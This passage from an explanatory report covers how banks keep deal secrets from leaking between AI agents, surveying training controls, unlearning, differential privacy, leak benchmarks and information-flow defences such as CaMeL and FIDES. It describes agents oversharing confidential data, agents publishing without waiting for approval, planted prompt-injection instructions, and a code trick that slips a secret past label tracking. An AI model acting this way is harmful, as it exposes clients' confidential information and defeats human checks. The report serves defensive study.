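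As a compromise, Microsoft's software looks for a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Finding the best such combination is too slow in a large company, so the software starts from each access list already in use, collects the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of them. Microsoft sells an early version as part of Copilot Tuning.

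The rule is only as strict as the access lists, which may leave most documents open to all staff, as iManage says happens at many organisations. Permissions also change. When a banker leaves a deal team, the bank has to withdraw their access to the model as well as the files, because it can't remove one person's documents from the weights.

A cheaper version uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. The deal agent loads the deal adapter, and the trading agent loads a different one. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes an adapter for each level of access and a small trained network that selects one according to the organisation's key. Ordinary software that can open only the permitted adapter would be easier to audit than a trained network, and it would do the same job when each agent belongs to one compartment.

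Adapters give less protection when a system combines them to answer one question. *PermDoRA* (2026) found that the domains behind its adapters remained distinguishable, with a score of about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and concluded that combining adapters gives no strong guarantee of privacy. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that separate variants need more computing and maintenance with each added role, and *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) adds that they are hard to distribute securely. A bank with two agents can manage two adapters, but a law firm with thousands of matters would probably do better to keep client material out of training altogether.

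### Filtering the training data

A model can't memorise a document that was never in its training data. Most of the evidence on filtering comes from developers of general models, who already use it to keep out dangerous knowledge. They worry that someone who obtains the weights will fine-tune the missing knowledge back in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which undoing the filtering took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning.

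*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this. It reproduces the apparent resistance with little effort in an unfiltered model by changing the mathematical form used to represent the weights, which affects how fast fine-tuning can alter them. It concludes that filtering itself may contribute little. In *DETER*, the newest of these studies, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model to do badly on medical text while it was learning from filtered data. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The same objection may apply here, because *DETER* also measures resistance by the amount of fine-tuning needed.

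The dispute matters less to a bank. An attacker can teach a model biology again because textbooks are public, but fine-tuning on public text will not restore the terms of a secret bid. Even critics of filtering accept that a model's weights contain no information about documents left out of training, provided those documents are independent of everything that remains. A bank's files seldom meet that condition, because removing the deal folder may leave behind a travel booking, a calendar entry and a lawyer's invoice related to the same deal.

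A filter that searches for the target's name would miss all three if they use the code name. The bank should instead select training data by source and exclude every system the deal team uses. It can still put the documents in the deal agent's context window when a task requires them, and the permission checks then work as usual. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model a company's business more effectively than putting documents in the context window, and makes each answer cheaper. Those advantages are probably worth giving up for documents about a bid that will be public in a few months.

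### Removing knowledge after training

Sometimes the bank will discover only after training that the deal folder was in the training data. Retraining without it is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model until it no longer produces certain content. These methods have often failed to remove the content permanently.

Much of the trouble comes from quantization, a routine step that compresses a model to save memory. Companies often do this before they put a model to use, for example by rounding each weight to one of 16 values (4 bits). Unlearning tends to change weights only slightly, so rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the nearest permitted values are 0.4 and 0.5, both numbers round to 0.4. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 4-bit compression restored up to 83% of the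 supposedly forgotten knowledge.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. None met all three goals of removing the content thoroughly, keeping the model useful and remaining effective after compression. Models that had passed a check at full precision produced the removed content again once they were compressed. A bank that uses unlearning must therefore test the compressed model that its agents run on.

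Newer methods withstand compression better. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes making each change to the weights large enough to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after 4-bit compression, its method kept word-for-word recall at 5.8 out of 100 on a test with news articles and 0.9 on a test with books. But compression raised the score for answering questions about the news articles by 9.4 points, so some knowledge came back. Glarou and Jaggi note that fine-tuning can also rapidly undo unlearning.

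Unlearning can reduce harm after a mistake, but a model that has undergone it shouldn't cross the barrier. If the bank had trained the deal documents into an adapter, it could delete the adapter instead, just as it can delete notes that an agent has stored outside the weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that allows training on a secret and still puts a mathematical limit on what the model reveals. The idea is to make the result of training almost the same whether or not any one record was included. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes Y,

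Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) allows a small chance of exceeding the limit that ε sets. The limit also covers anything people later do with the model, including asking it any question.

Suppose one document in the training data names the target. A model trained without that document would name the right company 0.2% of the time, by guessing at random among 500. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, training on the document can raise that rate to at most e² × 0.2% + 0.001%, or about 1.5%, which is a useful guarantee. With ε = 8, the formula gives almost 600%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

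The guarantee covers one record, but a deal produces many. For a group of k related records, ε grows to kε. If three documents name the target, an ε of 2 becomes 6 and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 81%. With four documents, there is no limit. The bank could count all the files on one deal as a single record, but it would then need far more noise. For this reason, Bhatt and colleagues consider the method unworkable for company data.

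To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much any one example can change the weights at each step, then add random noise to the change. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, built a version of Google's Gemma model this way, so the method is feasible for a whole language model. But the noise obscures useful patterns along with the secrets. In *TRAP*'s experiments, differential privacy erased most of the model's gains from fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four remedies and found that differential privacy sometimes reduced leaks the most, but was unstable and often made the model less useful.

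Some developers respond by raising ε until the model works well. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports private training runs with ε between about 3 million and 115 million, and states that the guarantee is meaningless at those values. A supplier's claim that a model is differentially private is therefore of little use to the bank unless the supplier also states the value of ε and what counts as one record.

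Private training may give the bank more protection than it needs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training guards against somebody who holds the weights, while most users see only the model's answers. If the trading desk can't copy the model, a less demanding method may be enough.

In one such method, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split the training documents into two halves and train a reference model on one half. While they train the main model on the other half, they penalise it whenever it gives a word a much higher probability than the reference model does. This discourages the main model from learning details found in only one half, while still letting it learn patterns that appear in both, such as how to value a company. On student essays and medical cases, the method brought memorisation close to that of a model that had never seen the data, with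 little loss of performance.

Their method gives no guarantee comparable to differential privacy, and it assumes that each secret appears in only one half of the data. A random split of the bank's files would put emails about the same bid in both halves. Both models would then learn the target's name, and the penalty would never apply. The bank would have to sort its documents by deal before splitting them, and any misfiled email that mentions the bid could weaken the protection.

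## What agents tell each other and keep in memory

Agents often need confidential data to do their work, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) points out. The deal agent can't write a memo about the bid without knowing the offer price. However carefully the bank limits access and training, it still has to rely on this agent to decide correctly whom to tell and how much to reveal. In tests, agents often reveal too much, even when nobody is trying to trick them.

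### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that whether a disclosure is proper depends on who receives the information and for what purpose. A disclosure is wrong if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which may properly go to a doctor but not to a bank's loan officer.

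The deal agent may tell the bank's lawyers the target's name so that they can check for conflicts of interest. It shouldn't give the name to the travel agency that books the deal team's flights, or to the same lawyers when they are reviewing an office lease. A filter that looks for secret words can't distinguish these cases, because the same name appears in all of them.

A company can't write down in advance which facts a model should share in every task. Sharma and colleagues use invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. That makes about 7,200 combinations of fact and task per person, and each needs its own decision about whether to share the fact. The model therefore has to judge each time it writes a message.

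Models have trouble judging what information to share. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites a test in which a measure of agreement between models and people fell from 0.8 to 0.1 as the cases became more complex. Recognising sensitive content also doesn't reliably stop models from leaking it. In another study the paper cites, models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

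### What AgentLeak found inside the system

Most privacy tests check only an agent's final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also checks the messages agents send each other before that answer. It describes a scheduling agent that sent another agent a patient's complete medical record, then produced a harmless appointment confirmation.

Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents receive 29 pieces of sensitive data but need only three for the task. Two experts rated each piece, and the agents were allowed to share it only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. They excluded 21 runs that timed out or had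 incomplete records, leaving 4,979.

El Yagoubi and colleagues looked for leaks in three ways. Software searched for canaries and for data in known formats, such as card numbers. A small language model then looked for paraphrases, such as "account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact sum. This model missed 7.4% of leaks in a separate test, and the whole procedure wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but false alarms push the rates up, and are more likely to occur in a run with many messages. False alarms were probably few, since an expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks confirmed 94.

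Canaries accounted for 8% of the detected leaks, known formats for 10%, and paraphrases for 82%. A bank that tests its barrier with canaries alone could therefore miss most of what its agents leak.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output, but a leak inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
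| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

In their final outputs, two agents leaked less often than a single agent, which leaked in 43.2% of runs. The authors acknowledge that the difference may be because the coordinator received more structured instructions. But the two-agent system also leaked through channels that a single agent doesn't have. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, and their shared memory leaked in 46.7%.

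In 41.7% of runs, information leaked into the messages or memory but not into the output. This is a share of all runs, including those without a leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an output check would miss. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an output check would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. Checking the messages as well would have caught all of them, because every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the output.

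Half the scenarios included an attack, such as malicious instructions in a document, but attacks don't explain the results. The leak rates were almost the same in the runs without one, at 26.6% for outputs, 69.3% for messages and 46.4% for memory.

All five models came out in 2024 and were already old when they were tested, between October 2025 and January 2026. The rates also depend heavily on the model, as the large gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large shows. For both reasons, they are a poor guide to any particular system today.

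### When sharing between agents counts as a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues count a run as a leak if one agent sends another even one piece of data that the task doesn't need. An unnecessary date of birth counts the same as a whole medical record, whether or not anyone outside the system sees the data. Many engineers would dispute this definition when the agents belong to one company and work on the same task.

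The paper justifies it by data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should use and share no more personal data than its purpose requires. It argues that each extra copy can later end up in a log or reach an agent that an attacker controls, but doesn't claim that every unnecessary disclosure is a breach of confidentiality.

How serious this is depends partly on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. A single organisation can secure or delete the messages, but in a shared system a message may put the data permanently beyond the sender's control.

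When a bank sets up an information barrier, one organisation runs both agents but has promised to keep them apart, so the useful test is whether the recipient belongs to the same compartment as the sender. The barrier fails if the deal agent sends the target's name to the trading agent, even though the name never leaves the bank. Sending too much to another agent on the deal team is untidy but doesn't breach the barrier. AgentLeak's 68.8% therefore doesn't measure how often a barrier leaks.

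Ogundoyin and Ikram came closer to measuring one, because they recorded whether each recipient was authorised. They ran 485 scenarios with the agents arranged in different ways, from a pair to larger groups and hierarchies. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Disclosure to agents outside the original pair was 0% when the pair had nobody else to tell, but rose to as much as 52.2% in other arrangements. The 52.2% is more informative because the data spread through ordinary cooperation, without any hijacked or malicious agents.

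The bank's chain of deal, legal and funding agents could easily have this problem, since the legal agent may include too much of the deal memo in its summary. Each message looks reasonable to the agent sending it. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar risk when agents share one growing context, where a secret can reappear much later in another agent's work. Models may also leak more to each other than to people, and *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that they do so with personal data.

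Leakage also depends on the software that connects the agents. When Ogundoyin and Ikram changed only this software, leakage varied by a factor of 150. A leak rate that a supplier measured on its own set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the bank's.

### Newer models

Later models still overshare, though some much less than others. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on simulated office tasks in which an agent had to pass on essential facts and withhold sensitive ones. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and more useful models often committed more violations. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) attributes the violations to models' inability to tell useful data from information that is inappropriate in the context.

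AgentCIBench, a test by the UKP Lab, a research group in Darmstadt, gives some reason for optimism because some capable agents leaked far less than others. The agents carried out tasks in simulated apps, and among those that were good at the tasks, leak rates ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time. A bank that compares models should therefore ask for the refusal rate as well as the leak rate.

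Cyberhaven, a data security company, ran the test with the most recent models in November 2026. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that the company told agents to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data marked as confidential. They made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 57 of 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16. The other two models therefore made confidential information public in 30 of 40 runs. The models included GPT-6.1, Kimi K3, and versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026).

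Cyberhaven has an interest in alarming results because on 5 November it launched a product for securing the data that agents use (Cyberhaven, 2026), although the test didn't include that product. The test covered only one task in one simulated company, and it gave an agent that was writing for the public access to board papers. The 87% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents leak information in ordinary use. The finding that agents can leak confidential information is better supported, because people reviewed 29 runs and confirmed that such information had become public in all of them.

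The two press accounts describe the agents' instructions differently. 商傳媒 reports that the instructions explicitly asked for confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identified as confidential. The result is considerably worse if the agents were explicitly told to maintain confidentiality.

The test's most useful finding is that an approval step protects little if the agent decides when to ask and what to mention. Whenever an agent asked for permission, the simulated user told it to use its own judgement. This made the test harder to pass, but it explains only some of the failures. In 69 of the 87 runs with a leak, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 runs it published before the user had replied. The harness should hold back every publication and show a person the exact text. The bank should also grant permission to publish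 separately from permission to read, since the deal agent needs the valuation but has no reason to post anything on the web.

Agents have also leaked information outside tests. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, reports that those affected included a Fortune 500 company and a leading AI lab. A filter that reads only text would probably have missed these leaks. An agent can also reveal a fact without writing or uploading anything. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites a study of web agents that disclosed information through clicks, scrolling and navigation. A deal agent that repeatedly opens the target's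 investor pages could reveal the bid in the same way.

### Memory and reasoning text

Stored memory makes contextual integrity harder to maintain because it separates a fact from the occasion when someone shared it. Suppose a banker uses one assistant for everything and mentions the bid while asking for help with a contract, and the assistant saves a note. A week later, the banker asks it to arrange dinner with a trader, and the harness loads the note along with the banker's food preferences.

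Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of situation with pairs of models. One model acted for an invented person and had all of the roughly 147 facts about that person in its memory. The other played a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. The researchers took the facts the first model should have withheld and measured leakage as the share it stated in full. With no instruction about privacy, a small Qwen model leaked about 1.6% of these facts in a one-turn conversation and 4.9% in a six-turn one.

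These percentages aren't directly comparable with AgentLeak's much higher ones, because AgentLeak counts runs with at least one leak, while Sharma and colleagues count leaked facts. If 100 of a person's facts are improper to share for a task, a rate of 4.9% means that about five of them leak in one conversation.

The paper concludes that leakage compounds as conversations get longer, but its results support this only for some models. Leakage tripled for the small Qwen model, hardly changed for a larger one, and stayed below 1% for a Llama model. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked fastest in the first turn or two, so much of the leakage would happen before a limit on length took effect. All seven models were fairly small and freely available, and none was a leading model of 2026.

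Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can expose private data even when the answer doesn't. In a smaller AgentLeak test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent protected data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. The data appeared even more often in their logged reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% for tools and 85% for logs. The agent sometimes considered a sensitive fact and rightly kept it from the tool, but it remained in the log.

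Reasoning may also make models leak more in their answers. Sharma and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked 2.2% of the facts it should have withheld when it reasoned first, and 1.8% when it didn't. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.0% and 3.6%. The differences are small, and the models also shared more of the facts the task required when they reasoned, so reasoning may just make them share more information in general.

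A bank should keep the deal agent's reasoning, because investigators may need it to find out why the agent acted as it did. But it should treat the agent's logs as deal documents and let only people and monitoring software with access to the deal read them. The same rule should apply to memory that several agents share. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that shared memory often holds agents' intermediate reasoning. If the trading agent can read that memory, it can read the deal agent's reasoning about the bid.

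### Telling agents to keep secrets

The easiest remedy is to instruct agents to protect private information, but this works much better on final answers than on what agents tell each other. In a set of AgentLeak scenarios without attacks, a privacy instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. The models may have learned to withhold private information from users but not from other agents.

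Sharma and colleagues applied contextual integrity by telling their models to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything. Leakage by one small Qwen model fell by two percentage points, but leakage by the Llama models and the larger Qwen models changed much less. Another instruction told the models not to share private information but also stressed that completing the task was of the utmost importance. It raised average leakage by 39%. A bank that adds a privacy rule to an agent's instructions should therefore check what else it tells the agent to do.

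Agents also break explicit rules when disclosure helps them reach an agreement. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study of negotiations in which models leaked information they had been told not to disclose up to 56% of the time. Instructions are worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but a barrier can't depend on them.

### Giving each agent only what it may pass on

An agent can't repeat information it never received. If the travel agency needs only dates and cities, the bank can have a separate agent book the flights and give that agent only the dates and cities. This data minimisation happens before the model starts work, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement or on a filter that recognises paraphrases.

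El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a related control, a program that removed unneeded data from messages and memory before the other agent saw them. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required data that the program had removed. Leaks in the final output stayed at about 8% because the program didn't check it. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, with all sharing of sensitive data between agents banned, the agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks. How many tasks agents can still complete therefore depends on how accurately the bank can specify what data each one needs.

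Limiting an agent to information its recipient may see is easy for a flight booking but hard for a deal memo. An agent writing the memo has to read the valuation even if the recipient may see only the conclusion. A bank can split the work between two agents. The first reads the files and fills in a short form with fixed fields, and the second writes the memo from the form alone. The form is also far easier for a person to check than several pages of prose.

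An agent can reconstruct confidential information from several disclosures that are harmless on their own. Suppose one agent tells the trading agent that the deal team is working on a carmaker, another mentions a German law firm, and a third asks about a factory in Leipzig. No message names the target, but together they may identify it. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study in which telling agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions.

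### Placeholders

A bank can also replace sensitive values with placeholders and put the real ones back later. The deal agent might refer to the target as "Company A" in a message to a formatting agent, and ordinary software would restore the name in the finished document. Some methods use fake values in the same format, such as another valid-looking account number, so that later programs don't reject them.

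Replacing all sensitive data makes agents much less useful, because some recipients need the real values. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore built a filter called RECONS, which detects sensitive data and replaces it only if the recipient isn't allowed to have it. In their test, 96.7% of unauthorised disclosures got through without a filter, compared with 29.25% with RECONS and 28.3% when they redacted everything. But RECONS preserved 94.1% of the allowed disclosures, while redacting everything preserved only 20.5%.

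Nearly a third of unauthorised disclosures still got through, which is far too many for a barrier around a takeover. Almost all of these leaks (95.5%) happened because the filter didn't recognise the sensitive data. If it had recognised everything, only about 1.3% of the unauthorised disclosures would have got through. The bank can help by giving the filter a list of its deals' code names, targets and prices, but the list won't help it catch "the carmaker we discussed on Tuesday". Automatic tracking of labelled data may do better because it doesn't have to recognise the secret in the text.

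The filter also needs information about who will receive the data. Only two of AgentLeak's seven channels, messages between agents and reads from shared memory, identify a recipient. A log entry or a saved file could reach anybody, so the bank should filter it under the rules for the least trusted person or agent that might read it.

Placeholders work better for names and account numbers than for facts whose meaning the agent needs. If a message describes "Company A" as a Bavarian maker of electric vans with 4,000 employees, the placeholder hides very little. Replacing numbers causes errors, because an agent that receives a fake offer price will calculate the wrong premium. The bank should do such calculations inside the deal compartment and release only the result, if the recipient is allowed to have it.

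### Clearing memory between tasks

Clearing an agent's memory stops it from carrying a secret from one task to the next, and software can do this without identifying which facts are secret. But clearing memory doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere or prevent the kind of oversharing within a single task that AgentLeak and Cyberhaven measured.

An agent that forgets a mistake is likely to repeat it, which can harm security as well as convenience. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file, collected all the computer's settings instead and exposed working passwords. The assistant read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. Udinmwen blames such behaviour on agents' lack of institutional memory and disregard of past warnings. The bank should therefore turn each warning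 into a fixed rule in the harness, where it will survive a reset and the agent can't ignore it.

Keeping a separate memory for each deal is usually better than clearing everything. The deal agent can then use its notes from last week's negotiations when it returns to the same bid, but starts without them when it works on another. The record of what the agent has read, which the Brewer–Nash rules rely on, must stay with those notes.

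## Tracking restricted information while an agent works

Information-flow control can stop a secret without recognising it, which a filter can't do. Software labels each piece of data when an agent reads it, and gives every result the combined labels of the data that went into it. Before the agent sends anything out, the software checks whether the label allows the recipient to see it. If the deal agent paraphrases the offer letter, the paraphrase has the same label as the letter.

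### Labels in the two-agent bank

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. The agent may send an email only if every recipient is on the email's list.

Suppose the deal team and the trading desk may both read the bank's file on a supplier, but only the deal team may read the offer letter. The deal agent then works through these steps:

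| Step | What the deal agent does | Who may read its output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the supplier file | Deal team and trading desk | Allowed |
| 2 | Asks the trading agent about the supplier's shares | Deal team and trading desk | Allowed |
| 3 | Reads the offer letter | Deal team | Allowed |
| 4 | Saves a memo in the deal folder | Deal team | Allowed |
| 5 | Sends the trading agent a summary of the memo | Deal team | Blocked |
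| 6 | Asks the trading agent to move a meeting | Deal team | Blocked |

At step 5, the agent's wording of the summary makes no difference. Step 6 shows a drawback, because the message has nothing to do with the bid. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model drew on, so the software assumes that it drew on all of them. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict approach that works out which documents influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those alone.

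The same method can track whether data is trustworthy. The user's request counts as trusted, while emails, web pages and the other side's contracts count as untrusted. The software then blocks any action with serious consequences if untrusted data may have influenced the decision to take it. If someone hides an instruction in a contract for the deal agent to send its notes to an outsider, the trust rule blocks the email, because the agent may not email anyone after reading the contract. The secrecy rule would also block this email, because the outsider isn't on the list of readers, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting files.

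Attackers plant such instructions in practice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found them on public web pages, and a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model they tried. Models are getting better at resisting them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. But a model that ignores planted instructions can still overshare when there are none, so the secrecy check is still necessary.

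### One model plans and another reads

An agent that takes on the label of everything it reads soon can't do much. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools, so a planted instruction can only make it give a bad answer.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, implements this idea by tracking the values in a program. Suppose a banker asks the deal agent to summarise the other side's draft contract and email the summary to the bank's lawyers.

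1. The planning model sees the banker's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that opens the contract, has the reading model summarise it, and emails the summary to the lawyers.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It puts the contract's text in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model writes the summary. The interpreter records which data the summary came from and who may receive it.
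4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the summary and the address against the bank's policy for that tool.

A hidden instruction in the contract can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before the contract was opened. The instruction could still do harm by changing values the program uses. If the program takes the lawyers' address from the contract, an attacker can change the address, and the check at step 4 has to catch the change. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives altered addresses and file names as examples of what this check is for.

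Planning everything in advance makes the agent less adaptable. If the contract refers to an appendix in another file, an ordinary agent opens the appendix, while CaMeL can open it only if its program allowed for that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as one of three gaps in its security, along with manipulated output and side channels. A banker who pastes part of the other side's email into a request therefore exposes the planning model to untrusted text.

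### FIDES keeps the planner's context clean

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system in which the planner still works step by step and sees some results before choosing its next step. FIDES keeps one label for the planner's whole context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model that has no tools answer a question about it. If the planner opens the variable, its context takes on the stricter label, and the software may refuse its later actions.

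Some tasks require the planner to use information from hidden data. For example, it should create a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the reading model to yes-or-no answers, and it records this answer type in the label. A policy can then accept yes-or-no answers from untrusted text while blocking free text, because one bit is too little to carry a planted instruction.

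Even one bit can reveal an entire secret. For example, a trader can learn that there is a bid from having an order refused. The bank can reasonably make an exception for short answers drawn from untrusted data, but it shouldn't let short answers about the deal folder leave the deal compartment.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Researchers plant malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo with GPT-4o to compare FIDES with a basic agent that takes on the label of everything it reads. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each completed when there was no attack.

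| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES. The researchers examined those three and concluded that the attackers hadn't achieved anything the policy forbade.

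FIDES therefore lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks alone would block, except in travel, where the policy already permitted most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model can't fix some of the remaining failures, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids.

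Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version on all of AgentDojo and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. These results deserve some caution because they come from the developers of a competing system, though other reruns have also found a large loss in task performance when CaMeL's policy checks are on.

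AgentDojo measures whether an outsider can hijack an agent, which is only part of what a barrier must prevent. In the FIDES test, the software hid untrusted data in variables but did not treat confidentiality as a reason to hide data. The results are good evidence that labels stop hijacking, but much weaker evidence of how many tasks a deal agent could complete when nearly everything it reads is confidential.

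### Noninterference

The strictest standard for these systems is noninterference, which requires that what an outsider sees not depend on the secret. Suppose two copies of the bank differ only in whether the bid is going ahead. If the trading agent sees the same messages, files and refusals in both copies, it can't learn about the bid from them, however well it reasons. Because language models vary their answers, the standard requires the trading agent to be equally likely to see any given thing in either copy.

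FIDES is designed to meet a weaker standard called explicit secrecy. This standard prevents an agent from copying a secret into a message, but doesn't prevent the secret from influencing which actions the agent takes. If the deal agent books a large meeting room only when the bid is going ahead, anyone who can see the room calendar learns something about the bid, even if the booking has no title.

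Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would be too restrictive. Once an agent could have read a secret, the software would have to block nearly all of the agent's actions that outsiders could see. That objection is strong for a personal assistant that handles private and public matters together, but weaker for a bank with a separate agent in each compartment, because the deal agent has little reason to act outside the deal team. The bank could give the few jobs that need outside contact, such as booking rooms, to an agent that doesn't know whether the bid is going ahead.

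### A leak through a step that never ran

CaMeL blocks an obvious kind of indirect leak. If a program says "if the bid is going ahead, email the trading desk", the interpreter notices that the decision to send depends on a secret and refuses. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that a program can avoid this check with two extra variables. Their example leaks whether an account balance is above a threshold. The same trick in the bank would look like this:

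```
a = True
b = True
if bid_is_on:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
if b:
    send_message("trading desk", "hello")
```

If there is a bid, the program sets `a` to false, and the interpreter labels `a` secret because the change depended on the bid. The program then skips the line that would change `b`, so `b` is still true and labeled public, and the interpreter allows the message. If there is no bid, `a` stays true, the program sets `b` to false, and no message goes out. The trading desk learns about the bid from whether "hello" arrives.

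The interpreter misses this because it raises a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable, and here the secret determines which line doesn't run. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described the problem in 1974.

An outsider would struggle to exploit this in a single CaMeL agent, because the planning model writes the program before it receives any untrusted text. But the planning model in a deal agent could itself write these lines to tip off the trading desk, and every check would pass. Garby and colleagues found other gaps in the tracking. For example, inserting untrusted data into fixed text made the data count as trusted.

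### One bit at a time

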